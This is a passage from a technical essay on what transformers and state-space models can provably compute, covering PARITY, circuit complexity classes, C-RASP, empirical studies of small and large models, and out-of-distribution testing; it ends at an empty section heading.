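If attention scores lie between −1 and 1, one token in a thousand can receive at most about 0.7% of the attention. In an input of n tokens, changing one digit moves the attention output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. The feed-forward blocks can enlarge this change only by a fixed factor, so after a fixed number of layers the effect on the final output still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When changing one digit reverses the correct answer, the network therefore gives almost the same probabilities for two long strings that need opposite answers. Its average prediction loss over all long strings can then be little better than that of a coin toss.

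### A transformer that computes PARITY

Two years later David Chiang and Peter Cholak published "Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention", in which they set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes PARITY for strings of every length. A marker stands at position 0, before the digits, and n counts all the tokens including the marker. The positional encoding supplies the fraction i/n for each position i, and also whether i is odd. The network then takes three steps:

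1. Attention averages over all tokens equally. If k digits are ones, this gives k/n. A similar average that counts only the marker gives 1/n.
2. The feed-forward block at each position compares i/n with k/n. It outputs 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. The second attention layer weights odd and even positions differently, which makes the final output positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

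For 0110, n is 5 and k is 2, so position 2 stands out. Because 2 is even, the network outputs "even", regardless of the digit at position 2.

The signal in step 2 has size 1/n and comes from a single position. Averaging over n positions in step 3 shrinks it to roughly 1/n², which is about a millionth for a string of a thousand digits. The sign is still always correct, so the network classifies every string correctly, but with very little confidence. This is compatible with Hahn's result for soft attention, which limits confidence but not accuracy. His result for hard attention doesn't apply, because this network averages over many positions.

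Chiang and Cholak also used layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, to make the network assign high probability to its answers. Hahn assumes that no step enlarges a small difference by more than a fixed factor. But layer normalisation can turn a difference of a millionth into a large one if the designer leaves out the tiny constant that normally prevents division by zero.

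Both papers are about expressivity, so Chiang and Cholak's weights are a counterexample to the claim that no transformer can compute PARITY, even if training never produces them. The weights depend on a positional encoding that language models do not normally have.

### Circuits and counting programs

Theorists often compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Like a transformer, a shallow circuit does a lot of work in parallel but takes few steps in sequence.

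AC0 is the class of tasks that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that AC0 contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the digits are ones.

TC0 is the same except that the circuits may also contain threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. These gates make PARITY easy to compute. In the first layer, one gate outputs 1 if the input has at least one 1, the next if it has at least two, and so on up to n. Another gate then alternately adds and subtracts these results, starting with the first. For 0110 the results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the number of 1s is even. With three 1s the sum would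 be 1, which means the number is odd.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that an idealised transformer with hard attention and no causal mask can compute only functions in AC0. An idealised transformer with soft attention can compute only functions in TC0, because threshold circuits can carry out the sums and divisions of a weighted average in constant depth.

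Both classes are only upper limits. These transformers can't do any task outside TC0, and they may be unable to do some tasks inside it. Multi-digit addition is in AC0, the smaller class. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all those possibilities at once. The circuit limits therefore don't rule out addition, although *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of what a transformer confined to TC0 cannot do in one pass.

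C-RASP approaches the question from the other side. It is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into causal transformers with soft attention, so a program that solves a task proves that some transformer can. Its main instruction counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition:

C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where B(j) is true

A C-RASP program solves MAJORITY by counting the ones and the zeros and comparing the two counts. C-RASP cannot solve PARITY because, although it can add and compare counts, it cannot check whether a count is even when the count can be arbitrarily large.

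### How the assumptions change the verdict

A network's precision is the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Chiang and Cholak's network has to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, so it needs more bits as strings get longer. The bfloat16 format, which is common in deep learning, keeps eight significant bits, so it rounds both 500/1000 and 501/1000 to 0.5.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of numerical precision. With fixed precision, the number of bits stays the same whatever the input length. With log precision, it grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to number every position. With mixed precision, it is fixed except when attention computes averages. The table combines the paper's results with the circuit limits. Averaging hard attention, in the last row, divides attention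 equally among all positions that tie for the highest score.

| Idealised transformer, answering immediately | Known limit | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, no mask | Within AC0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Soft attention, fixed precision | Within AC0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Soft attention, mixed precision | Same power as C-RASP | Possible | Impossible |
| Averaging hard attention, log precision | Within TC0 | Possible | Possible |

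Every row is a theorem about "transformers", and none contradicts another. Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect what a transformer can compute. With one way of rounding, fixed-precision soft attention can track only changes that are never undone, such as a variable that a program sets once. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the same design can recognise some further patterns if the computer instead adds floating-point numbers from left to right.

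The choice of activation function can also change whether an impossibility result holds. Earlier work proved that threshold-gate networks of fixed depth can compute PARITY only if their number of connections grows faster than the length of the string. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this limit does not hold for networks at least three layers deep if their units use a sigmoid, which is smooth, instead of an abrupt threshold.

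Width, the number of values in each token's vector, matters as well. A wide enough feed-forward block could store the answer to all 2^n strings of length n, so the circuit limits require that width grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Other proofs put a number on the width that a task needs. In 2024 Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou considered questions that combine two facts, such as who someone's grandmother is, given a list of mothers. They proved that one attention layer with H heads, vectors of d values and p bits per value must sometimes fail on n people if

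H(d + 1)p < n log n

The left side is roughly the amount of information the heads can pass to the final position. The proof doesn't extend to networks with several layers.

Size also affects what C-RASP can show. Altabaa and colleagues prove that it needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that ordinary attention does efficiently, because C-RASP's attention averages over earlier positions equally and can't focus on the relevant one.

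All these limits apply to a transformer that answers immediately. A transformer that can write intermediate tokens can solve PARITY easily by writing "even" or "odd" after each digit, since it needs only its last word and the next digit to continue. Yuan and colleagues report that a transformer of constant depth and precision that writes T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. But according to *LED* (2026), if the number of steps grows only in proportion to log n, the limits remain AC0 for constant precision and TC0 for log precision. So a constant-precision transformer that writes around ten tokens for a thousand digits, and around twenty for a million, still can't solve PARITY at every length.

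### Do TC0 and NC1 differ?

Some impossibility results depend on a conjecture. One example task is to say where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A circuit can combine the instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand instructions take about ten rounds. This puts the task in NC1, the class of tasks that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the length of the input.

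NC1 contains TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the cup task is as hard as any task in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the cup task is outside TC0, and no log-precision transformer can solve it for lists of every length without intermediate steps. If the two classes are the same, this argument fails, although transformers might still be unable to do the task for another reason.

Trusted conjectures can turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof. Those results have lost their proofs, but they are not necessarily false, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

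The conjecture about TC0 and NC1 appears to have remained open through the autumn. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November, still states it as an assumption. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none has a title about the conjecture. In late November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. But Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

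Another November result, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), illustrates how hard it is to prove limits on circuits. It proves that circuits for a certain task with N input bits need at least about N(log N)^η gates, for some positive η, which is only slightly more than one gate per input bit. Separating NC1 from TC0 would require showing that constant-depth threshold circuits for a task like the cups need more gates than any fixed power of N.

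The proofs that hard-attention transformers and C-RASP programs can't compute PARITY don't depend on any such conjecture. The limits in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) don't either, but they apply only to decoders with constant precision. They hold even if those decoders write a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens.

### State-space models

In "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" (2024), William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that Mamba and similar models are also within TC0 when they use log precision. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, these models can't solve the cup task for lists of every length either, even though they are recurrent. Recurrent networks seem well suited to the task because they can store the current arrangement and update it after each instruction.

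The reason is the same property that makes them fast to train. A simplified version of their update is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where h is one number in the state, and a_t and b_t depend on the current token. The state after many tokens is a sum of products of these numbers, and threshold circuits can multiply and add long lists of numbers in constant depth. Older recurrent networks apply a non-linear function at every step, so the calculation doesn't reduce to such a formula. The proof also fails if a_t is a matrix that can mix the entries of the state in a way that depends on the token. Multiplying such matrices can itself be the cup task, with one matrix for each rearrangement. Merrill and colleagues showed that state-space models modified in either way can solve the task.

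Even the range of values allowed for a_t can matter. The update above computes PARITY if h starts at 1, b_t is always 0, and a_t is −1 for each 1 in the string and 1 for each 0. The state then ends at 1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. This method doesn't work if a_t can't be negative.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer from which Kimi Delta Attention derives, multiplies its state by factors that include 1 − β, where β is its write strength. This factor is never negative when β is between 0 and 1. If the range of β is extended to 2, the factor can be −1, and some fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet can then solve any given state-tracking task with a finite number of states, including the cups. Whether a recurrent network can track state therefore depends on its design, and a design that can may differ from one that cannot only in the range of β.

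Limited precision usually takes abilities away from a network in these proofs, but it can also add them. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with exact arithmetic, linear recurrent networks without negative factors cannot recognise parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet without negative factors that uses rounding to tell whether a string of identical symbols has an even length, which is parity for strings of only ones.

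### A limit on the number of outputs

Some proofs use so few properties of transformers that they cover other designs as well. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume only that a network's internal vectors stay within some radius r and that it can't distinguish values closer together than some precision ε. A prompt of m vectors with d entries each is then one of at most

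(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable prompts. If the network always picks the most probable next token, each of these leads to one output, so the formula also limits the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n sequences of length n. Once n exceeds

m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

there are more sequences than distinguishable prompts, so the network can't produce all of them. For example, suppose d is 1,000, 1 + 2r/ε is also 1,000, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The limit is then about 638 output tokens per prompt vector.

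That doesn't prevent a transformer from copying a text, because the prompt is as long as the output. But Meyer and colleagues prove a second result that does affect copying, which is that each transformer can produce only a finite number of sequences, even with prompts of unlimited length. Beyond some length, the share of possible sequences that it can produce falls exponentially. Random sampling doesn't remove the limit, because any sequence that the network can't produce by always choosing the most probable token has a probability of at most 50%.

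Meyer and colleagues state that their bounds apply to any architecture with bounded internal representations and finite precision. They say only that Mamba "may" be included, because the hidden states of such models can grow without limit, which makes the analysis harder. So the proof can be applied to another architecture only after someone has checked that its assumptions hold there.

The bound also grows with the network's width and precision. Every transformer has sequences it can't produce, but the proof doesn't identify any sequence that no transformer can produce. Similarly, Hahn's theorem shows that no single hard-attention transformer computes PARITY for strings of every length, though a large enough one can compute it for any given length.

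## Do trained models, small and large, behave as the proofs predict?

The proofs have conflicting results for the same task because each is about a different idealised transformer. Altabaa and colleagues tested which idealisation best predicts how real networks behave. They worked out which tasks should be easy or hard for transformers under each of seven theories, then compared these predictions with what small transformers learned and what five large language models could do.

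### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Three of the theories call a task easy if it is in AC0, if it is in TC0, or if a C-RASP program solves it. The other four are:

- Star-free covers what causal transformers with hard attention can do. They can check the order of symbols but can't count in cycles, as PARITY requires.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) models each token as a computer with little memory. The computers exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds and can do unlimited work in between.
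- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) splits the input in two and limits how much information can pass from the first part to the second. No theorem links it to transformers.
- Sensitivity is the only theory about learnability. It classes a task as hard if the number of digits that could each reverse the answer grows, on average, in proportion to the length of the input.

The 19 tasks include PARITY, MAJORITY, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets, and INDEX, in which the network must return the symbol at a given position. In k-hop induction, the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, move one place to the right, and repeat this k times. In other tasks, it must decide whether a graph contains a certain edge or path.

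Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

1. Same length: they trained four-layer transformers with rotary positional encoding on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size. Each network had at most 65,536 training examples.
2. Longer inputs: they trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine ways of handling position.
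3. Pretrained models: they gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each task and three solved examples. Reasoning was off, and sizes went up to 128.

The first two experiments used five random seeds per configuration. To pass, a model needed 90% on a scale where the best constant answer usually scores 0. A task counted as easy if at least one model passed at the largest size (and, for longer inputs, at every smaller size too). This rule is generous because one lucky seed is enough.

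The table shows how many predictions matched the results. For comparison, the last row gives the score, derived from the study's results, of someone who calls every task hard.

| Theory | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
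| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Every task is hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Among the theories that cover every task, C-RASP did best, and only C-RASP beat the simple rule on longer inputs. For pretrained models, none of the theories beats the simple rule. C-RASP's 12 out of 17 is therefore weak evidence that it captures what limits large models, because almost any pessimistic theory would have scored well.

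Predictions of "hard" were more reliable than predictions of "easy". In the same-length experiment, the seven theories made 40 "hard" predictions, of which 34 were right (85%), and 83 "easy" ones, of which 47 were right (57%). One reason is that some theories, such as TC0, only set an upper limit, so "easy" means only that the proof doesn't rule the task out. Other "easy" predictions rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, which training may never find. C-RASP's "easy" predictions were an exception, with six of seven right.

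### Correct predictions with the wrong explanation

Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity all class PARITY as hard, and every network failed it. But the first three concern expressivity, specifically whether one network can handle strings of every length. A limit of that kind can't explain why these networks failed at eight digits, because only 256 such strings exist, few enough for the network to memorise. Even with the largest training set, in which each string appeared about 256 times, the five networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right.

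Altabaa and colleagues suspect that Sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. The average sensitivity of a task f is

s(f) = average over strings x of the number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with digit i flipped)

In PARITY, flipping any digit reverses the answer, so the average number of digits whose flip changes the answer is n. In MAJORITY, a flip matters only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced, so the average for a hundred digits is about 8. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer's answer is as sensitive to the input as PARITY requires, it is also sensitive to the weights. The weights that solve the task then lie at isolated points where a small change ruins the result, and training rarely reaches them. But each run lasted only 2,048 steps. Some of the transformers that learned the hierarchical rule for questions needed far longer, so PARITY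 on eight digits may still be learnable with more training.

In the edge task, the network has to determine whether a given edge is on a list. The task counts as hard under C-RASP, and the networks failed when trained only on the final answer. The team then put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not. With these changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%. Because the team made both changes at once, it's unclear which helped more, but a small transformer can evidently learn the task.

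The networks may also have failed at k-hop induction because four layers and 65,536 training examples were too few. They solved the two-hop version only at the shortest length and never solved the three-hop version. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, found that GPT-2-style models trained from scratch can learn to answer questions that need two to four steps, but that the data they need grows exponentially with the number of steps and the number of layers grows linearly.

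### Positional encoding and seeds

The results on longer inputs depended heavily on how the network encodes position. The clearest case is Dyck-1, the set of correctly nested strings with one type of bracket, such as (()()). After each bracket, the network must name every symbol that could legally come next. When nesting could be arbitrarily deep, one of the 135 networks (27 configurations with five seeds each) solved the task at every length up to 256 pairs. It had four layers, no positional encoding and an extra token marking the start of the text. With each of the other four seeds, the same configuration failed at one or more of these lengths.

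C-RASP predicts that unlimited Dyck-1 is easy, because a program can count opening and closing brackets and compare the totals. But when rotary networks were trained and tested on inputs of the same length, they solved it only up to 64 pairs. The study therefore grades unlimited Dyck-1 as hard at the same length and easy on longer inputs. When nesting was at most four deep, it was graded easy at the same length and hard on longer inputs.

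No single positional encoding worked for every task. Networks with the sinusoidal encoding of the 2017 transformer generalised to longer inputs on a restricted version of INDEX, and those with relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, did so on one-hop induction. Only networks without any positional encoding did so on unlimited Dyck-1. A researcher who had tested only rotary encoding, which many current models use, might have concluded that transformers can't generalise to longer inputs on that task.

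None of the seven theories explains these differences. Researchers have proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers only transformers with absolute positional encodings or none. It also assumes an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly and favours simple solutions. In actual training, according to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), success on longer inputs is often sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate, and accuracy always falls eventually.

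C-RASP is still a useful guide to which languages trained networks can handle at longer lengths. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages that C-RASP can express. For the other languages, accuracy fell steadily as the strings got longer. The pattern held across random seeds.

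### Large models on the same tasks

The small networks solved MAJORITY and INDEX at lengths up to 256, but none of the five pretrained models solved either at length 128. Pretrained models could find an edge on a list, which the small networks hadn't learned to do from final answers alone. Otherwise, the pretrained models reliably solved only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether every digit is a 1.

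The failure at MAJORITY can't be a limit of transformers in general, since much smaller ones learned it. The comparison is also uneven, because each small network was trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of one task, while the large models were given three solved examples of length 12. Testing whether a large model could learn MAJORITY would require fine-tuning it, which Altabaa and colleagues did not do. They suggest that tokenisation, training data and learning many tasks at once all affect which abilities large models acquire. An effect of data appears in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), where transformers did better on algorithmic tasks after first training on abstract material such as strings of brackets.

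When the team let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most versions of the tasks up to length 128. The exceptions were nested brackets, addition and one version of INDEX that combines three digits. The bracket failures probably come from the answer format, which requires a list of legal symbols after every bracket. Depending on the format, 3% to 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not have changed any grade. The theories cover only immediate answers, so these successes don't contradict them. But the scores without reasoning are a poor guide to what GPT-5 can do in ordinary use.

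### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretraining on vast amounts of text overcomes the limits that theory predicts. They used C-RASP with added positional information to predict which retrieval and copying tasks transformers can still do on longer inputs.

In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query character, and must return the character to the right or left of the query in the string. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or last occurrence. In the copying tasks, the model repeats a string forwards or backwards, and the string may or may not contain repeated characters.

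The team prompted Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with strings of 10 to 50 characters. It also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 characters, then tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

| Task | Should extend to longer inputs? | Llama and Qwen, prompted | GPT-2, fine-tuned, on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a character that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
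| Neighbour of the first of several occurrences | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last of several occurrences | No | Poor | Loses accuracy |
| Copy without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy with repeats | No | Near perfect forwards, worse backwards | Loses accuracy |

The prompted models did not behave as the theory predicts. They were good at copying strings with repeats, which should be difficult to extend to longer strings, and poor at finding the first of several occurrences, which should be easier. In every matched pair of tasks, they also did better on the rightward version than on the leftward one, with every prompt and at every length, although the theory predicts no difference between the two directions.

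Veitsman and colleagues think this rightward advantage comes from pretraining. Recalling what followed the same word earlier often helps a model predict the next token, while recalling what came before it helps less. In line with this, blocking the attention paths that look up the following token ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying. Blocking the paths that look up the preceding token had the opposite effect.

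In a harder test of copying, the team gave the models paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin, each about 500 tokens long. A token is ambiguous if different tokens follow it at different places in the paragraph. In one example, "magnam" came before "velit" in one place and before a full stop in another. The model wrote "velit" where the full stop belonged, then inserted an extra phrase. Almost every error in all the models began at an ambiguous token. Only about 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, although they probably made up a larger share of the text, since a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous.

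This agrees with the prediction that copying is difficult when tokens repeat, but repetition doesn't always prevent copying at this length. With the same prompts, even the smaller Llama and Qwen models copied 500 passages from recent scientific papers, each about 500 tokens long, without a mistake. Those passages surely contain many repeated words too, so meaning and grammar probably help the models track their position in the text.

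Fine-tuning largely removed the left–right difference, and GPT-2 then performed perfectly on every task that, in theory, it should be able to extend to longer strings. On tasks outside C-RASP, it learned the training lengths but still lost accuracy on longer strings. This is the study's best evidence that an architectural limit survives pretraining.

However, it comes from one fairly small model with absolute positional encoding. The Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding, for which nobody had proved the link between C-RASP and generalising to longer inputs. When Veitsman and colleagues trained small rotary transformers from scratch to copy strings without repeats, the models didn't copy longer strings perfectly, although C-RASP can express the task. The team got perfect results only by repeatedly using networks trained to retrieve a single character.

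### One task with two results

The two studies seem to contradict each other on one task. In Altabaa's one-hop induction task, the model must give the symbol after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, which is essentially Veitsman's task of finding the right-hand neighbour of the last occurrence. C-RASP can express neither task. Yet 5 of Altabaa's 27 configurations generalised from length 32 to 256, while the fine-tuned GPT-2 couldn't reliably generalise from 100 to 200.

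The test strings probably explain much of the difference. Altabaa and colleagues used four symbols and never repeated a symbol immediately. Going back from the end of such a string, each position from the second onwards has a one-in-three chance of holding the wanted symbol if no later position held it. The probability that the last occurrence is more than 20 positions back is therefore

(2/3)^19 ≈ 0.0005

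Making the string longer barely changes this. A network that searches only the last 20 positions would almost always be right, and C-RASP with information about position can express that search. Veitsman and colleagues instead put every occurrence of the query in the first half of their longer strings, so at length 200 GPT-2 had to look back about 100 characters or more. The experiments also differed in positional encoding, which was relative in Altabaa's successful networks and absolute in GPT-2. So Altabaa's success doesn't refute the limit Veitsman observed, and one of C-RASP's three wrong predictions on longer inputs may be due to the choice of test strings.

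The two studies' conclusions are also compatible, up to a point. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining "cannot fundamentally rewrite the architecture's core inductive biases". Altabaa and colleagues stress that the abilities of large models depend on data and training as well as architecture. Both can be true if data can determine what a model does well at familiar lengths, while architecture limits how far beyond those lengths its solution works. The results of Veitsman and colleagues fit this division, because fine-tuning removed the left–right difference but not the difficulty with last occurrences.

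Much more evidence would be needed to support the "always" in the title *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?*. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned only one model, and that a limit on longer inputs may hardly matter for a model already trained on very long texts.

### From small models to larger ones

Small networks can also help predict which of two architectures will do better at a larger size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) drew such predictions from networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks. Allen-Zhu then checked them by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens each.

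One prediction from the tiny networks was that "Canon layers" help transformers. These layers add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them in average score across 13 benchmarks. An earlier comparison of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on only 100 billion tokens had shown no clear gain. So tests on tiny networks were a better guide to this result than that much larger experiment on ordinary text.

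The Canon design also restricts rotary encoding to a quarter of each attention head's dimensions. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years among 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, which was longer than the transformers' training texts, and asked models for one of the years. Standard transformers answered correctly at most 2.6% of the time, while those with the Canon design scored between 26.7% and 70.2%. A modest change to the design can therefore determine whether an ability extends to longer inputs, even in models with several billion parameters.

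*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) suggests instead that small artificial experiments exaggerate the importance of architecture. It optimised architectures for particular datasets and found that the choice of architecture mattered a great deal for small algorithmic tasks but very little for code and ordinary language. But the language results measure average prediction quality, which can hide specific weaknesses. All of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models with linear attention or similar recurrent layers predicted Wikipedia text better than the standard transformer. Yet with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best of them found the birth year only 68.2% of the time, compared with over 97% for the transformers.

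Absolute scores carry over less well than comparisons. Allen-Zhu also gave the models three people's birth years, then added three more people and stated only whose birth year each of them shared. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the added people without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and every other model scored close to the guessing rate. Yet a small transformer with Canon layers had learned an artificial multi-step retrieval task almost perfectly. Failure after a trillion tokens of web text is therefore better evidence about the data and the amount of training than about what a transformer can learn.

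Newer models do better on a related task, combining facts from memory without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, whereas earlier studies had found little genuine success. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani informally tested two OpenAI models on 24 questions. He puts the limit at roughly four or five steps for GPT-6 Astra and two or three for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

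Astra's success may not be evidence about the standard transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once per token, though OpenAI says it limits this looping. Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before each token. To separate the effect of looping from that of extra computation, someone would have to train looped and ordinary models on the same data.

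Results on multi-step questions give reason for caution about the retrieval limits too. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* warns that its fine-tuning experiments alone might have suggested that models fundamentally can't combine facts to answer such questions, although the models succeeded in other settings.

A better test of Veitsman's claim would fine-tune several large open models to find the last occurrence of a character, with long gaps before the end of the string, then test them on strings several times longer. The models should include some with rotary encoding and some with no positional encoding, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although that model's recurrent layers would make it harder to attribute a success to attention. If a standard transformer succeeded across many seeds and lengths, GPT-2's failure would seem to come from its encoding or training. If all the models failed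 after learning the task perfectly at the training lengths, the case for an architectural limit would be much stronger. Fine-tuning the same models on MAJORITY would test Altabaa's side, because the theory and the results from small networks both suggest they should learn it.

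## How far does a failure on out-of-distribution tests reach?

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it differs systematically from the model's training data. In earlier examples, GPT-2 lost accuracy on strings because they were longer than any it had trained on, and small transformers moved the wrong verb when forming questions. Such failures are the usual evidence for the claim that transformers cannot generalise beyond their training data.

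"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes a relation between a test and a training set. A parity question with 50 digits is OOD for a network trained on at most 20 digits, but not for one trained on up to 100. An OOD failure is therefore a failure after particular training, and a conclusion that leaves out the training is incomplete.

The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines the relation with probabilities. If x is an input and y is the right answer, a test is OOD when

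p_test(x, y) ≠ p_train(x, y), where p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the right answers stays the same. In a label shift, the same input has a different right answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A model trained on software reviews that calls the mascara review negative has correctly applied what it learned, so its mistake is not evidence of a weak architecture. In a full shift, both the inputs and the rule change.

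Researchers also describe shifts by what they changed:

| Shift | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Parity of up to 20 digits | Parity of 50 digits |
| Combination | Operations A then A, A then B, and B then A | B then B |
| Function class | Points on straight lines and points on waves | Points on the sum of a line and a wave |
| Text source | Sentence pairs written from image captions | Sentence pairs from scientific texts |

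Success on one kind of out-of-distribution test doesn't imply success on another, and a failure can be just as specific. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the combination shift in the table by training transformers from scratch on short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved every letter one place to the left in the string. The models wrote an intermediate string and then the answer. They got everything right on combinations from the training data. On the missing combination, they still wrote the intermediate steps correctly, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right. The models quickly learned the missing combination when the team added a share of about 0.015% of examples of it.

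The word "mirage" in the title suggests a verdict on step-by-step reasoning in general. But Zhao, Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between training and test, not to architecture or scale. They support this with a bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no test input could have occurred in training, as with a new combination, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. Since the error can never exceed B, the bound allows both complete success and complete failure on such a test, and only experiments can show which happens.

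### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't check whether a test is out-of-distribution for most large models, because the developers have not published the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for tests where researchers simply assume that the test data differ from the training data. Its examples include BIG-bench, a large benchmark with several tasks meant to measure generalisation. BIG-bench's creators ran it on models whose training data had not been disclosed.

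If a test assumed to be out-of-distribution resembles the training data, both success and failure on it can be misread. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes. If a model fails despite having had plenty of similar examples in training, the failure is real but has nothing to do with generalisation.

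One response is to estimate the overlap from models whose training data are public. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have no more than 5% overlap between their training data and a set of unusual images. Its argument about closed models relies on this result, so it holds only if the developers of closed models chose broadly similar data.

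Another response is to train a model for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a character-level model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, then misspelled a chosen share of the words, with one typo in each. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos are OOD for this model by construction. As in other controlled experiments, the model had to be small.

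### Lines, waves and headlines

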